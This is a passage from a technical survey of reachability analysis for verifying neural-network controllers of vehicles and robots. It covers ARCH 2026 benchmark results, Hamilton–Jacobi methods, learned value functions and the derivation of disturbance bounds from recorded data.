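The network's output also has to stay linked to the state, or the calculation loses the same cancellation as it did with separate intervals. The lane-keeping car shows how much of it each method keeps. Give it a two-unit network as its controller:

u = −0.5 max(0, y) + 0.5 max(0, −y), with y = e + v.

This always equals −0.5y, so the car behaves exactly as it did with K = 0.5. However, software that relaxes the two units separately doesn't account for the fact that they cancel exactly.

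If the offset e is within r of the centre and the camera error is at most 0.20 m, the network's input y is within R = r + 0.20. The upper line of the second unit is −0.5y + 0.5R, and the lower line of the first is αy. Substituting both gives

u ≤ −(0.25 + 0.5α)y + 0.25R,

and the lower bound is the same with −0.25R. With α = 0.5, the command is −0.5y to within 0.25R. Putting this into e' = e + u + w keeps the link between the offset and the steering, and the half-width of the reachable set follows

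r' = 0.5r + 0.10 + 0.25(r + 0.20) + 0.05 = 0.75r + 0.20.

Starting from 0.10 m, the different methods give these results:

| Treatment of the network | After one step (m) | Long-run limit (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for offset and command | 0.300 | none; grows for ever |
| Equal slopes, as with zonotopes | 0.275 | 0.80 |
| Best α at each step, or approximate stars | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Split at y = 0, or exact stars | 0.200 | 0.30 |

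Only the last row proves that the car stays within 0.35 m.

The camera error widens the network input in this calculation, which increases the next offset in two ways. It adds 0.10 m because the car actually steers on the wrong reading. With equal slopes, it adds another 0.05 m because the lines must cover a wider range of y and so fit the ReLU less closely. This 0.05 m comes from the relaxation and disappears after the split.

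Everett and colleagues do the same for systems with many variables. They write the vehicle model as x' = Ax + Bu + w and bound each variable of the next state in turn. The sign of the corresponding entry of B determines whether the upper or lower bound on the network's output gives the more extreme value for that variable. They substitute that bound, set the disturbance and measurement error to their worst values, and maximise the resulting linear expression over the current set of states.

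In their test on a small network controlling a point mass, keeping the dependence greatly reduced the error, measured as the ratio of the computed area to the area of a box around simulated states, minus one. When they computed command limits first and then applied them to every state, the error was 654,556. The joint calculation reduced it to 1,590 in about the same time, and dividing the starting set into 16 pieces reduced it to 34, in 0.26 seconds. A slower method based on semidefinite programming had an error of 207 after 43 seconds, or 12 after 670 seconds with the same division.

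They also analysed a quadrotor model with six state variables, with measurement errors of up to 0.001 and disturbances of up to 0.005 in every variable. Computing the sets for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, took 0.11 seconds. The resulting boxes remained useful for that long, but the errors and disturbances were small and the flight was short.

A real controller usually reads its sensors at fixed intervals and holds each command until the next reading. Reachability tools model this by adding the command to the state as a variable that stays constant between readings. At each reading, they bound the network's output, then bound the vehicle's motion until the next reading, often with Taylor models.

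How the vehicle model and the network exchange information also matters. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, say that earlier tools such as CROWN-Reach typically pass only intervals from the model to the network, which discards the dependence. Sasaki and colleagues say instead that CROWN-Reach combines the Taylor models and CROWN's linear bounds symbolically. Their account is probably more reliable, because they include CROWN-Reach's developers.

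### The 2026 ARCH competition

The annual ARCH competition directly compares such tools on complete closed loops. In 2026, it covered four tools and 12 benchmarks on the same hardware, though not every tool was run on every benchmark. CORA passes polynomial zonotopes through the network. CROWN-Reach uses CROWN's bounds for the network and Taylor models for the vehicle, while JuliaReach uses zonotopes and Taylor models. immrax combines CROWN with intervals or polytopes and assumes the controller acts continuously. The table gives the main results from Sasaki and colleagues, except those on collision avoidance. A dash means they list no result.

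| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.5 s | verified, 0.1 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | verified, 8.0 s | verified, 10.5 s | verified, 7.1 s | – |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Simple airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s | – |
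| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 s | verified, 0.6 s | verified, 4.1 s | falsified |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | verified, 67 s | verified, 825 s | – |
| Cart balancing a pole | verified for a smaller start, 227 s | unknown | – | – |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables and must climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. Its starting position and velocity can each be off by 0.4 in every direction. CROWN-Reach divided this set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Two other tools verified the full set, so JuliaReach's "unknown" result there reflects the looseness of its calculation. On the double pendulum, CORA's result was inconclusive, so no tool was best on every problem.

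All three tools that attempted the airplane problem found a failure. JuliaReach started the airplane from the highest value in every starting range, and the airplane broke its limit on sideways position within 0.7 seconds. This is a fault in one controller for a very simplified model, so it is weak evidence about real aircraft. The model sets mass, gravity and the main moments of inertia to 1 and ignores separate aerodynamic forces.

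No tool solved the docking problem for its full starting set, even though the spacecraft's motion is linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that rises with distance from the target and is therefore nonlinear in the state. The spacecraft can also start very close to that limit. At the corner of the starting set nearest the target, its speed can be 0.396 when the limit is 0.403, so a small over-approximation is enough to exceed the limit. JuliaReach did verify the rule after halving the range of starting velocities.

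The networks in these benchmarks are small, with at most about a thousand units and five hidden layers. None has more than 12 inputs, whereas even a small camera image has thousands of pixels. Verifiers that analyse a network by itself can handle some much larger networks. Most tools struggled with the cart-and-pole benchmark, probably because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the bounds loosen over many more steps.

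Progress on the benchmarks has also slowed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 12 problems with these four tools and NNV. Sasaki and colleagues say the returning tools' verdicts were essentially unchanged a year later. The main change was speed. After JuliaReach's developers rewrote parts of it, the double-pendulum proof took 14 minutes instead of 40.

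The 12 benchmarks barely test safety under noise and disturbance. None includes sensor noise, and only the unicycle has an explicit bounded disturbance, an error of up to ±0.0001 in its acceleration. If the controller did not correct for it, this error could change the speed by at most 0.001 and the distance travelled by about 0.005 over the full 10 seconds, which is small compared with a goal region 1.2 long and 0.4 wide. JuliaReach also treated the disturbance as constant during each run, so its result does not cover a disturbance that varies. The VerticalCAS collision-avoidance benchmark lets the pilot choose among several accelerations, but in the other problems essentially all the uncertainty is in the starting state. "Verified" therefore means safe from every specified starting state with perfect sensors. The tools could include measurement error by widening the range of inputs to the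 network, as Everett and colleagues do, but the competition does not show how many of the proofs would still hold.

### Sampled and continuous control

The single pendulum is the clearest case in which tools produced opposite results. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 radians, and the controller must keep the angle between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 seconds to 1 second. Three tools verified the benchmark as written, in which the controller issues a new command every 0.05 seconds. immrax instead updated the command continuously, and in a simulated run from the upper corner of the starting set, the angle was still above 1 radian at 0.5 seconds.

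A simpler system shows how holding a command can help. Suppose a controller reduces a car's offset at a rate, in metres per second, equal to the offset in metres. With continuous control, an offset of 1 metre shrinks to e^(−0.5), or 0.607 m, after half a second. If the controller updates the rate only every 0.05 seconds, the offset shrinks by 5 percent over each interval and reaches 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599 m. The held command is slightly stronger because it was set earlier, when the car was further out. If the offset had to be at most 0.60 m by then, only the sampled controller would pass. The same effect probably explains the pendulum result, where the controller also has to reduce an angle by a deadline.

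Both pendulum verdicts can therefore be correct, since they concern different closed loops. An engineer should use the one that matches the installed controller. (In 2026, the attitude-control benchmark is less clear: the competition's table marks immrax's result as falsified, but the accompanying text says that immrax verified it.)

Small changes to the vehicle model can matter just as much. Tran and colleagues analysed a cruise controller whose network was trained on a linear model. On that model, they verified that the car kept a safe distance when the car ahead started at 29 to 30 m/s and then braked hard. When they added air drag with a coefficient of 0.0001 and switched from discrete to continuous time, every case they tested was unsafe. At 30 m/s, this drag is equivalent to changing the commanded acceleration by only 0.045 m/s², though the switch to continuous time may also have contributed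 to the result. The 2026 cruise-control benchmark uses the same drag coefficient, but the car ahead brakes less hard, and all four tools verified that the following car keeps a safe distance.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Most verification work takes the controller as given, but an engineer can also change the controller if the computed reachable sets are too wide. The ARCH navigation benchmark tests this with two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each update uses individual states. The other was trained with a small set around each state, and its updates took the whole set into account.

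CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and had to split the set repeatedly, but it verified the robustly trained controller in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds with 640 pieces for the standard controller and 22 seconds with 25 pieces for the robustly trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the robustly trained controller, in 7.6 seconds.

A likely reason is that set-based training discourages sharp changes in the command between neighbouring states. The linear bounds then fit more closely, and the true reachable set may also be narrower. Even a well-trained controller still needs a safety proof. In the double-pendulum benchmark, all three tools that attempted the controller labelled "more robust" found that it violated its limits, though those limits were tighter than the ones set for the "less robust" controller.

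### Differentiable reachability

Training can also penalise the size of the reachable set directly, which requires calculating how a small change in each network weight would affect that size. Older tools were not designed for this, and many are too slow to run thousands of times during training. Shen and Chou built DiffReach for this purpose. It stores each set as a centre, a matrix of dependencies and an interval for the remaining error, with an optional term for some curvature. These arrays never change shape, so a graphics processor can propagate many sets at once. DiffReach requires CROWN's upper and lower lines to have the same slope, so that the network's output has the same form as the other sets and keeps its dependence on the state.

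During training, DiffReach adds up the widths of the reachable set over all variables and time steps to get a total V. It then minimises

task error + λ × average of log(1 + V),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The logarithm keeps a few enormous sets from dominating the update. Early in training the sets can grow so large that learning becomes unstable, so the software starts with predictions one step ahead and gradually lengthens the horizon.

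Shen and Chou tested this on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. Across 1,000 random starting sets, the penalty produced much tighter reachable sets with only a slight loss of accuracy in prediction or tracking. They also used the sets for planning. The planner tried many action sequences and penalised those whose reachable sets came too close to an obstacle or grew too large. All planners succeeded about equally often under small disturbances, but under large ones the planner that used reachable sets and specially trained models succeeded more often than an ordinary planner, especially on the quadrotor. This planner also ran on a physical robot arm at about 10 plans per second, though they report only qualitative results from that trial.

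DiffReach can handle many more state variables than the ARCH benchmarks have. For six quadrotors coupled as if by springs, with 72 state variables in total, it computed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. Its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. Simulations miss some reachable states, so part of the extra width may be states the quadrotors can reach. The results were looser for a ten-joint arm with 40 variables. The computed range of its tip was 0.84 by 1.23, compared with 0.48 by 0.63 in simulation, and splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced it only to 0.74 by 0.90.

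Long time horizons remain a problem for continuous-time systems. When Shen and Chou extended the quadrotor runs to five times their original length, 42 percent of the reachable sets became infinitely large. Splitting the starting ranges of roll, pitch and yaw into eight pieces lowered this to 24 percent. When the vehicle model is itself a learned network, the sets cover the motion of that model, and they cover the real robot's motion only if the analyst adds a bound on the model's error as a disturbance.

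## Working backward from failure with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the backward reachable tube by assigning each state a number, the smallest safety margin the system will have from then on under the most harmful disturbances. The method is named after the partial differential equation that this number satisfies. It handles nonlinear motion and irregular failure sets directly because it does not enclose sets in boxes or zonotopes. However, the computer usually has to store the number at every point of a grid over the state space, which limits the method to a few state variables.

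### The value of a state

The analyst first describes the failure set F with a function l(x) that is positive outside F and zero or negative inside it. Usually l is the distance to the edge of F, negated inside F. The smallest value of l during a run measures how close the system came to failure.

The theory treats the run as a game between two players. The control tries to make this smallest value as large as possible, and the disturbance tries to make it as small as possible. The outcome under best play is the value function, which most papers write as V:

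M(x, t) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest l between time t and the horizon T

For example, suppose a car is p metres from a stopped lorry and approaching it at s metres per second. The brakes can slow the car by up to 6 m/s², but a slope or a slippery road can change this by up to 2 m/s² either way. Let l = p, so that failure means reaching the lorry. In the worst case the car slows by only 4 m/s² and needs s²/8 metres to stop. If the horizon is long enough for it to stop,

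M = p − s²/8.

At 20 m/s the car needs 50 m to stop. From 60 m away its margin is 10 m, so it can always stop in time. From 45 m the margin is −5 m, and the worst disturbance causes a collision even if the car brakes at once.

### The Hamiltonian and the variational inequality

No computer can try every sequence of commands and disturbances. The solver instead starts at the horizon T, where no time is left and M equals l, and works backward in small time steps. For each step it needs the rate at which the state's motion changes M, which is called the Hamiltonian:

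H = max over u, min over w, of ∇M · f(x, u, w)

Here f gives the state's rate of change instead of the next state, and the gradient ∇M lists how much M changes per unit of each state variable. For the braking car, the margin changes at a rate of −s + (s/4)(u − w), where u is the braking and w is the loss of braking. This rate is zero when u = 6 and w = 2, so a car that brakes fully keeps its margin even in the worst case. At 20 m/s with no braking and w = 2, the margin shrinks at 30 m/s.

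The value function satisfies a condition called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

min{∂M/∂t + H, l − M} = 0, with M = l at time T

Neither term is ever negative, and at every state at least one of them is zero. The term l − M cannot be negative because M is the worst margin from now on, including the present one. If M is below l, the worst moment is still to come, and M stays constant along the run under the best possible control and the worst disturbance. If M equals l, the system is already as close to failure as it will get, as when a car is driving away from the lorry.

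The solution also gives a safe command for each state, which is the u that achieves the maximum in H. An engineer can use these commands in a safety filter that lets any other controller drive while M is positive and switches to the safe command when M reaches zero.

### What the sign of the value shows

The system can stay safe up to the horizon from every state where M is positive. The states where M is zero or negative make up the backward reachable tube, from which the worst disturbance causes a failure whatever the control does.

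This rule needs two conditions that published versions of the theorem often omit (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026, *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*). The failure set must include its edge, and for each state and command, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, one without gaps or dents. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the disturbance can add a velocity of only −1 or +1, so it cannot cancel a gentler steering command, and the controller escapes from a state that is unsafe under the usual theorem.

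That mistake is only a false alarm. In a second counterexample, where the controller has to reach a target, the usual theorem implies that it can do so from a state where the disturbance can prevent it. M is exactly zero in both counterexamples, and Hirsch and colleagues say that practitioners have no immediate cause for concern. The convexity condition always holds for a disturbance, such as a gust, that can take any value in its range and affects the motion in proportion to its strength.

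### Why the standard theory needs the true state

In the standard game, the control responds to the true state x, with no measurement error. Suppose the braking car's radar reads up to 2 m too far. If the car waits to brake until the reading falls to 50 m, it may be only 48 m from the lorry and hit it, even though the analysis guaranteed that it could stop from 50 m.

Braking 2 m earlier solves this problem, but there isn't always such a simple correction. Suppose the car has to swerve around an obstacle and is 0.1 m to the left of the obstacle's centre. It should swerve left, but a camera error of 0.2 m can make it appear to be on the right, where the best command would be to swerve right. The best choice then depends on every position consistent with the readings so far, so a value function of the true state alone is not enough. Lin and colleagues note that allowing for this changes the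 structure of the game, and they leave it to future work.

Their framework, RoVer-CoRe, avoids the problem by analysing a controller that is already fixed. Because the controller no longer chooses anything, it doesn't matter that it lacks the true state. They combine the sensor, estimator, controller and vehicle into a single model whose only outside inputs are the disturbance and the perception error:

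h(x, w, v) = f(x, π(x + v), w)

H = min over w and v, of ∇M · h(x, w, v)

H no longer contains the maximum, and both remaining inputs are chosen to work against the vehicle. The result therefore shows whether this controller is safe, not whether a better one could be. The formula also replaces the camera with a bounded error v added to the true state. Lin and colleagues point out that this loses no generality because the bound can always be made wide enough, but a wider bound makes the result more pessimistic.

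The lane-keeping car is a discrete-time example. With K = 0.5 and the 0.25 m limit, l = 0.25 − |e|. At each step backward, M is the smaller of l and the worst value of M one step later. For a car at the lane centre, M is 0.25 m with no steps left, then 0.10, 0.025 and −0.0125 m with one, two and three steps left. The last value is negative, which matches the earlier backward calculation.

### Finding the worst perception error

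The minimum over v is hard to compute because the controller π may be a complicated function. For a simple controller, the software can find the minimum exactly. The lane-keeping command is −K(e + v), so the most harmful v is always at one end of its range, and the sign of the gradient shows which end. Lin and colleagues use the same reasoning for their taxiing controller. If a controller is stored as a table, the software can check every entry that the error could select. Finding the exact minimum also identifies the worst errors at each moment, which together give a failing run if the system is unsafe.

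For a neural network, a verifier based on CROWN instead computes a lower and an upper limit on each command over all allowed errors. The minimum then covers every command between those limits, including some the network would never send. These extra commands can only lower H, which lowers M and enlarges the tube, so the result is pessimistic but sound.

This resembles the shortcut that caused a false alarm for the lane-keeping car, but it loses much less precision because the software bounds the commands separately for each state on the grid. At a known offset e, the command lies within 0.10 m of −0.5e, and the next offset lies within 0.15 m of 0.5e, which is the exact range.

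### A rover in the dark

Lin and colleagues tested RoVer-CoRe on a simulated rover based on a NASA concept for long drives through the lunar night. The rover moves at 1 m/s among obstacles and estimates its position from camera images, which become less reliable in the dark. The researchers assumed the error bound grows by 0.1 m per second in each position coordinate and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

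The analysis covered a model predictive controller, which chooses each command by planning ahead and was stored as a table, and a neural network trained to imitate it. On a grid with 100 points for each of the three state variables and for time, computing the bounds on the network's commands took about 30 minutes, and computing the value function took about 20 seconds. The network had a larger unsafe region than the original controller at every horizon, partly because it imitates the controller imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands are loose.

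The 10,000-run random test that missed many unsafe states was run on the original controller. For that controller, the software finds the worst errors by checking the table, so loose command limits cannot explain the extra unsafe states. Several of the worst-case runs that Lin and colleagues recovered end in collisions.

They also used the method to decide when the rover should turn on its headlights. They first computed the tube for a rover with perfect perception, which contains the states where turning on the lights would be too late. They then treated this tube as the failure set and computed, for each state, the earliest time at which the growing error could take the rover into it. The rover can drive in the dark for that long. With this rule, it stayed safe when it started from the states that had previously led to collisions, and it still drove in the dark for significant periods.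 The network-controlled rover had to turn on its lights slightly earlier.

The guarantee depends on the assumed error growth and on the headlights removing all perception error. Real headlights would probably leave some error, and the tube computed for perfect perception would then be too small.

### The comparison with NNV 2.0

Lin and colleagues also compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, which propagates sets. Both tools analysed a rover with a small neural-network controller, one round obstacle of radius 1 m, and fixed error bounds of 0.5 m in position and 0.1 radians in heading. NNV computed the tube by running the motion backward from the obstacle. In continuous time, reversing the motion only changes the sign of its rate, so NNV did not have to invert the network.

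The table gives the volume of each tool's unsafe region, in square metres times radians. The obstacle accounts for about 20 of these units in each region, so the last column compares only the states outside the obstacle.

| Horizon (s) | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio outside the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
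| 2.0 | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

At 2.5 seconds, NNV marked 29 percent of the state space as unsafe, and RoVer-CoRe marked 9 percent. Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio between the two to the wrapping effect, which compounds from step to step. But the ratio does not rise outside the obstacle, so much of the gap probably comes from errors already present in the first half-second, such as those from putting a box around a round obstacle.

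Some of the gap also depends on how they set up NNV. Following its documented procedure, they replaced the set with a box (an interval hull) after every step. They cut the starting set into 100 slices by heading but did not divide it by position. Without the boxes, the ratio at 1 second fell from 2.4 to 2.0, but the number of sets grew so quickly that the calculation soon became intractable. The run times are not directly comparable either, because NNV ran on 24 processor cores (about 15 minutes) and RoVer-CoRe ran on a graphics card (about 27 seconds).

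The problem also suits a grid because it has only three state variables. NNV's underlying approach can handle systems with too many variables for a grid to fit in memory, such as the 12-variable quadrotor in the ARCH competition.

### The cost of a grid

A grid with 101 points per axis has about a million cells in three dimensions, a hundred million in four and a trillion in six. Even at 4 bytes per cell, storing one copy of the value function in six dimensions takes about 4 terabytes. The quadrotor would need about 10²⁴ cells.

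Faster hardware helps, but computing time still rises steeply as the grid grows. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) wrote a solver for graphics cards and timed it on a standard problem with three state variables, in which one vehicle pursues another. The solver took 9 milliseconds with 51 points per axis and 102 milliseconds with 101. On a pursuit problem with four variables, it took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. At the speed per cell of the three-variable run with 101 points per axis, a six-dimensional grid with as many points per axis would take more than a day.

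In three or four dimensions, a vehicle could therefore recompute its unsafe region while driving, for example when the road becomes slippery, instead of relying on one computed in advance. Weekly and Bayen have not yet compared the two approaches on a robot whose disturbances change.

If the controller uses a camera, producing its images can take longer than solving the equation. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) analysed an indoor robot with five state variables. They used a simulator to render the robot's camera view at each of 24 million grid points, then recorded the controller's response. The whole calculation took about 6.5 days, including 6 days to render the images and run the network. They estimate that simulating a full run from every grid point would have taken 11,000 days, because each run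 needs many new images. The grid method uses each image once and shares the result between runs.

They used the unsafe region to find specific faults. The robot tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow for it, and it ignored a glass door because it could see the floor on the other side. But their analysis covers only the images that the simulator renders in one fixed environment. RoVer-CoRe adds a bound for other perception errors.

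### How exact the answer is

The Hamilton–Jacobi equation defines the true unsafe region, and researchers often call the method exact, but the computed solution is an approximation. Unlike set propagation, which is sound even with poor settings, a standard grid solver can mark an unsafe state as safe. Its result approaches the true region as the grid becomes finer, but on any particular grid it can be wrong in either direction.

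Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with hj_reachability, the program that RoVer-CoRe uses. On the three-variable pursuit problem, the two unsafe regions differed by 4 cells out of about 11,200. On the four-variable problem, with default settings, their solver's unsafe region was 7.1 to 7.5 percent smaller. They traced the difference to how each program extends the solution past the edge of the grid and how much artificial smoothing it adds to keep the computation stable. When they matched these settings, the regions agreed to within 0.6 percent. But both programs use the same basic numerical scheme, so they could agree closely and still share an error.

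Refining the grid reduces the error, but Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues note in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) that it is hard to predict how fine the grid has to be. The value function often has sharp creases, where even very accurate schemes lose precision. Weekly and Bayen recommend treating a thin band along the boundary as uncertain, because rounding alone can change whether a state there counts as safe. An analyst could go further and call a state safe only if M exceeds a margin, but this is sound only if the margin is at least as large as the solver's error.

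This matters most when a verdict is close. In the taxiing study by Lin and colleagues, the grid points were 0.22 m apart across the runway, and a very small increase in the error bounds reversed the verdict. Numerical error could plausibly change a result that close. Their term "exact" therefore describes the minimum over perception errors, not the computed boundary.

### Learned value functions

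In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that estimates M at a given state and time. They measured how far the network's output was from satisfying the variational inequality at randomly chosen states and times, and trained the network to reduce that error, so they did not need examples of correct values. Training began at the horizon, where M is known to equal l, and gradually extended to earlier times. The network uses sine activation functions because the inequality depends on the gradient of M, which ReLU networks represent poorly.

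On the three-variable pursuit problem, the network's unsafe region differed from the one computed on a 101-point grid by 0.43 percent of the volume. Training took 16 hours. When Bansal and Tomlin rewrote the problem with six variables, training took 17 hours and gave similar accuracy, because training time depends on how complicated the value function is and not directly on the number of variables.

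DeepReach also solved a nine-variable problem in which one vehicle pursues two others. Analysts had usually approximated it by computing the unsafe region for each pair of vehicles and combining the results. DeepReach found additional unsafe states, from which the pursuer can force the other two vehicles to collide with each other. The pairwise method misses these because a manoeuvre that avoids one vehicle can lead into the path of another.

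However, training leaves some error, and a low average error doesn't rule out a large one at a particular state. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that this makes it hard to give any theoretical safety guarantee. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes DeepReach as using data inefficiently and struggling particularly with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints.

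### Checking a learned value function

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, recover a statistical guarantee by testing the learned result. They draw N random states from the region that the network marks as safe, simulate each one with the learned safety controller, and count the k runs that fail. They then choose ε so that

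Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer failures if a fraction ε of the region led to failure. If this chance is at most β, then the unsafe fraction is at most ε with confidence 1 − β. With no failures, the condition reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. For ε = 0.0001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, that takes about 368,000 runs.

Allowing a few failures can make the certified region much larger. On a nine-variable problem with three cars, lowering the guaranteed safe fraction from 99.999 to 99.974 percent enlarged the region by about 45 percent. If the network is too inaccurate, Lin and Bansal retrain it on the simulated outcomes. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, retraining produced a sizeable region that met a 99.99 percent requirement, whereas the original network had none.

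This guarantee limits the unsafe fraction of a region under the chosen sampling distribution, which is weaker than a proof that every state is safe. A vehicle that often starts in an unsafe part of the region could fail far more often than the limit suggests. The vehicle models in these tests also had no disturbance, so one simulation was enough to show whether a sampled state was safe. With disturbances, the tester would have to find the worst disturbance sequence for every sampled state, which Lin and Bansal leave to future work.

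CARe, the method of Solanki and colleagues, instead gives a bound that holds at every state. A solver searches the whole domain for a point where the network violates the equation by more than a set tolerance. If it finds one, they retrain the network near that point and search again. If it proves that no such point exists, the true value lies within

ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)

of the network's output, where ε₁ bounds the error at the horizon and ε₂ bounds the violation of the equation at earlier times. Lowering the network's output by this amount gives a sound unsafe region.

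So far the method works only for very small networks. Solanki and colleagues demonstrated it on a system with two state variables, using a network with 16 units. The tightest bound they could prove was 0.243, which is wide for a problem where the function describing the starting set never falls below −0.5. The final successful proof took about an hour and a half.

Other recent work aims to update the safe region as the surroundings change. In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026) trained a network to estimate the solution for different arrangements of obstacles. Their software tests several thresholds on the network's estimated value together and keeps the largest region that meets the required safety level. In simulations of a small mobile robot, it updated and certified the region in real time, again with a probabilistic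 guarantee.

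## Deriving worst-case error bounds from recorded data

Every proof so far assumes bounds on the disturbance w and the measurement error v, and holds only while the real values stay within them. Engineers can take these bounds from sensor specifications and physics, or derive them from recorded runs.

### Specifications and physical limits

Some bounds follow from how a device works. A sensor that rounds to the nearest centimetre adds an error of at most half a centimetre. Tyre friction limits a car's sideways acceleration to roughly 10 m/s² on a dry road, so an analyst can bound how hard another driver could swerve. Such bounds are reliable but often wide; few drivers, for example, swerve as hard as their tyres allow.

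Many specifications give only a standard deviation, which is not a bound. If a position sensor has bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm, about one reading in 370 is wrong by more than 15 cm. At ten readings a second, that is one every 37 seconds on average. No finite bound covers every error such a sensor could make, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off that some errors will exceed.

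### Set-based state estimation

Once the analyst has bounds on w and v, the vehicle can use them to narrow down its own state as it moves. Set-based state estimation keeps a set S of all the states the vehicle could be in. At each step, the software moves this set through the model, using the known command u and every allowed disturbance. It then keeps only the states that are consistent with the new reading y:

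Sₜ₊₁ = {f(x, u, w) : x in Sₜ, w in W} ∩ {x : y − x in V}

For example, suppose the lane-keeping car is within 0.10 m of the centre and its steering moves it by +0.05 m. If wind moves it by up to 0.05 m in either direction, its next offset lies between −0.10 and 0.20 m. The camera then reads 0.30 m, and since its error is at most 0.20 m, the offset must be between 0.10 and 0.50 m. Only offsets from 0.10 to 0.20 m satisfy both conditions. If the controller uses the midpoint of this range, the error in its offset is at most 0.05 m instead of 0.20 m.

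A safety proof has to allow for camera readings that don't narrow the predicted set, so it cannot rely on this improvement. In the failing run tabulated earlier, none of the three readings narrows the set, because each is consistent with all of it.

If the intersection is empty, the model or one of the bounds must be wrong. For example, if the camera had read 0.45 m, the offset would have to be at least 0.25 m, which is outside the predicted range, so no state would fit. However, bounds can be wrong for a long time without producing an empty intersection.

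Engineers use the same approach to estimate unknown model parameters, by keeping every value that fits the data to within an assumed error bound. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) points out that this bound is usually hard to specify for a real system. Too many models fit if the bound is too large, and there may be none that fit if it is too small.

### Reachset conformance

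Lützow and Althoff therefore start from the recordings and search for the smallest error bounds that explain them. They call a model reachset conformant if, at every time step, its reachable set of outputs contains every output the real system could produce. The real system then cannot produce an output that the model cannot reach, so a safety proof about the model's outputs also holds for the real system.

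The recordings consist of test cases, each with a nominal starting state and a planned sequence of inputs. For test case m and step k, let Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ be the model's reachable set of outputs. The optimisation problem is

minimise the sum over m and k of λₖ · size(Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾),

such that every recorded output lies in its Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾.

The weights λₖ determine how much each time step counts. The uncertainty sets are zonotopes whose generators have fixed directions and unknown lengths, and the software may also shift the zonotopes' centres. If the model's equations are known, the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. If the software also has to find model parameters or the equations themselves, the problem becomes nonlinear. Lützow and Althoff then settle for a good local optimum that still contains all the recordings.

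Suppose an engineer does not know the bounds on wind and camera error for the lane-keeping car. They switch off the steering, start the car exactly at the lane centre, and record the camera reading at the start and after one and two steps. Any nonzero reading comes from wind or camera error. If the wind bound is a and the camera bound is b, the three reachable sets have half-widths b, a + b and 2a + b. With equal weights, the software minimises the sum of these half-widths, 3a + 3b.

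| Recordings | Readings (m) | Camera bound b (m) | Wind bound a (m) | Long-run offset limit for K = 0.5 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run only | 0.10, 0.12, 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Second run added | 0.05, 0.13, 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The last reading of the second run doubles the wind bound. The engineer would have called the car safe from the first run alone, given a failure limit of 0.25 m. Under the bound from both runs, a car that starts within 0.10 m of the centre can exceed that limit at the fifth step.

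The recordings do not fully determine how to divide the error between wind and camera. A camera bound of 0.26 m with no wind would also contain both runs. The software rejects that pair because it makes the first two sets wider, but if it compared only the sets at the last step, the two pairs would tie. The choice matters for other controllers because with K = 1, the limit is a + b, which is 0.18 m for the chosen pair and 0.26 m for the alternative.

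Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that a finite number of samples can check conformance but not prove it, and note that the later safety analysis has to use the same reachability algorithm or a looser one. If the algorithm used to fit the bounds over-approximates, it may cover some of the recordings only because of its extra width, and a tighter algorithm could leave them out.

### Reachability without a known model

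In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021), Alanwar, Koch and colleagues assume a bound on the disturbance, find all linear models that could have produced the recordings, rather than choosing one, and propagate the state set through all of them.

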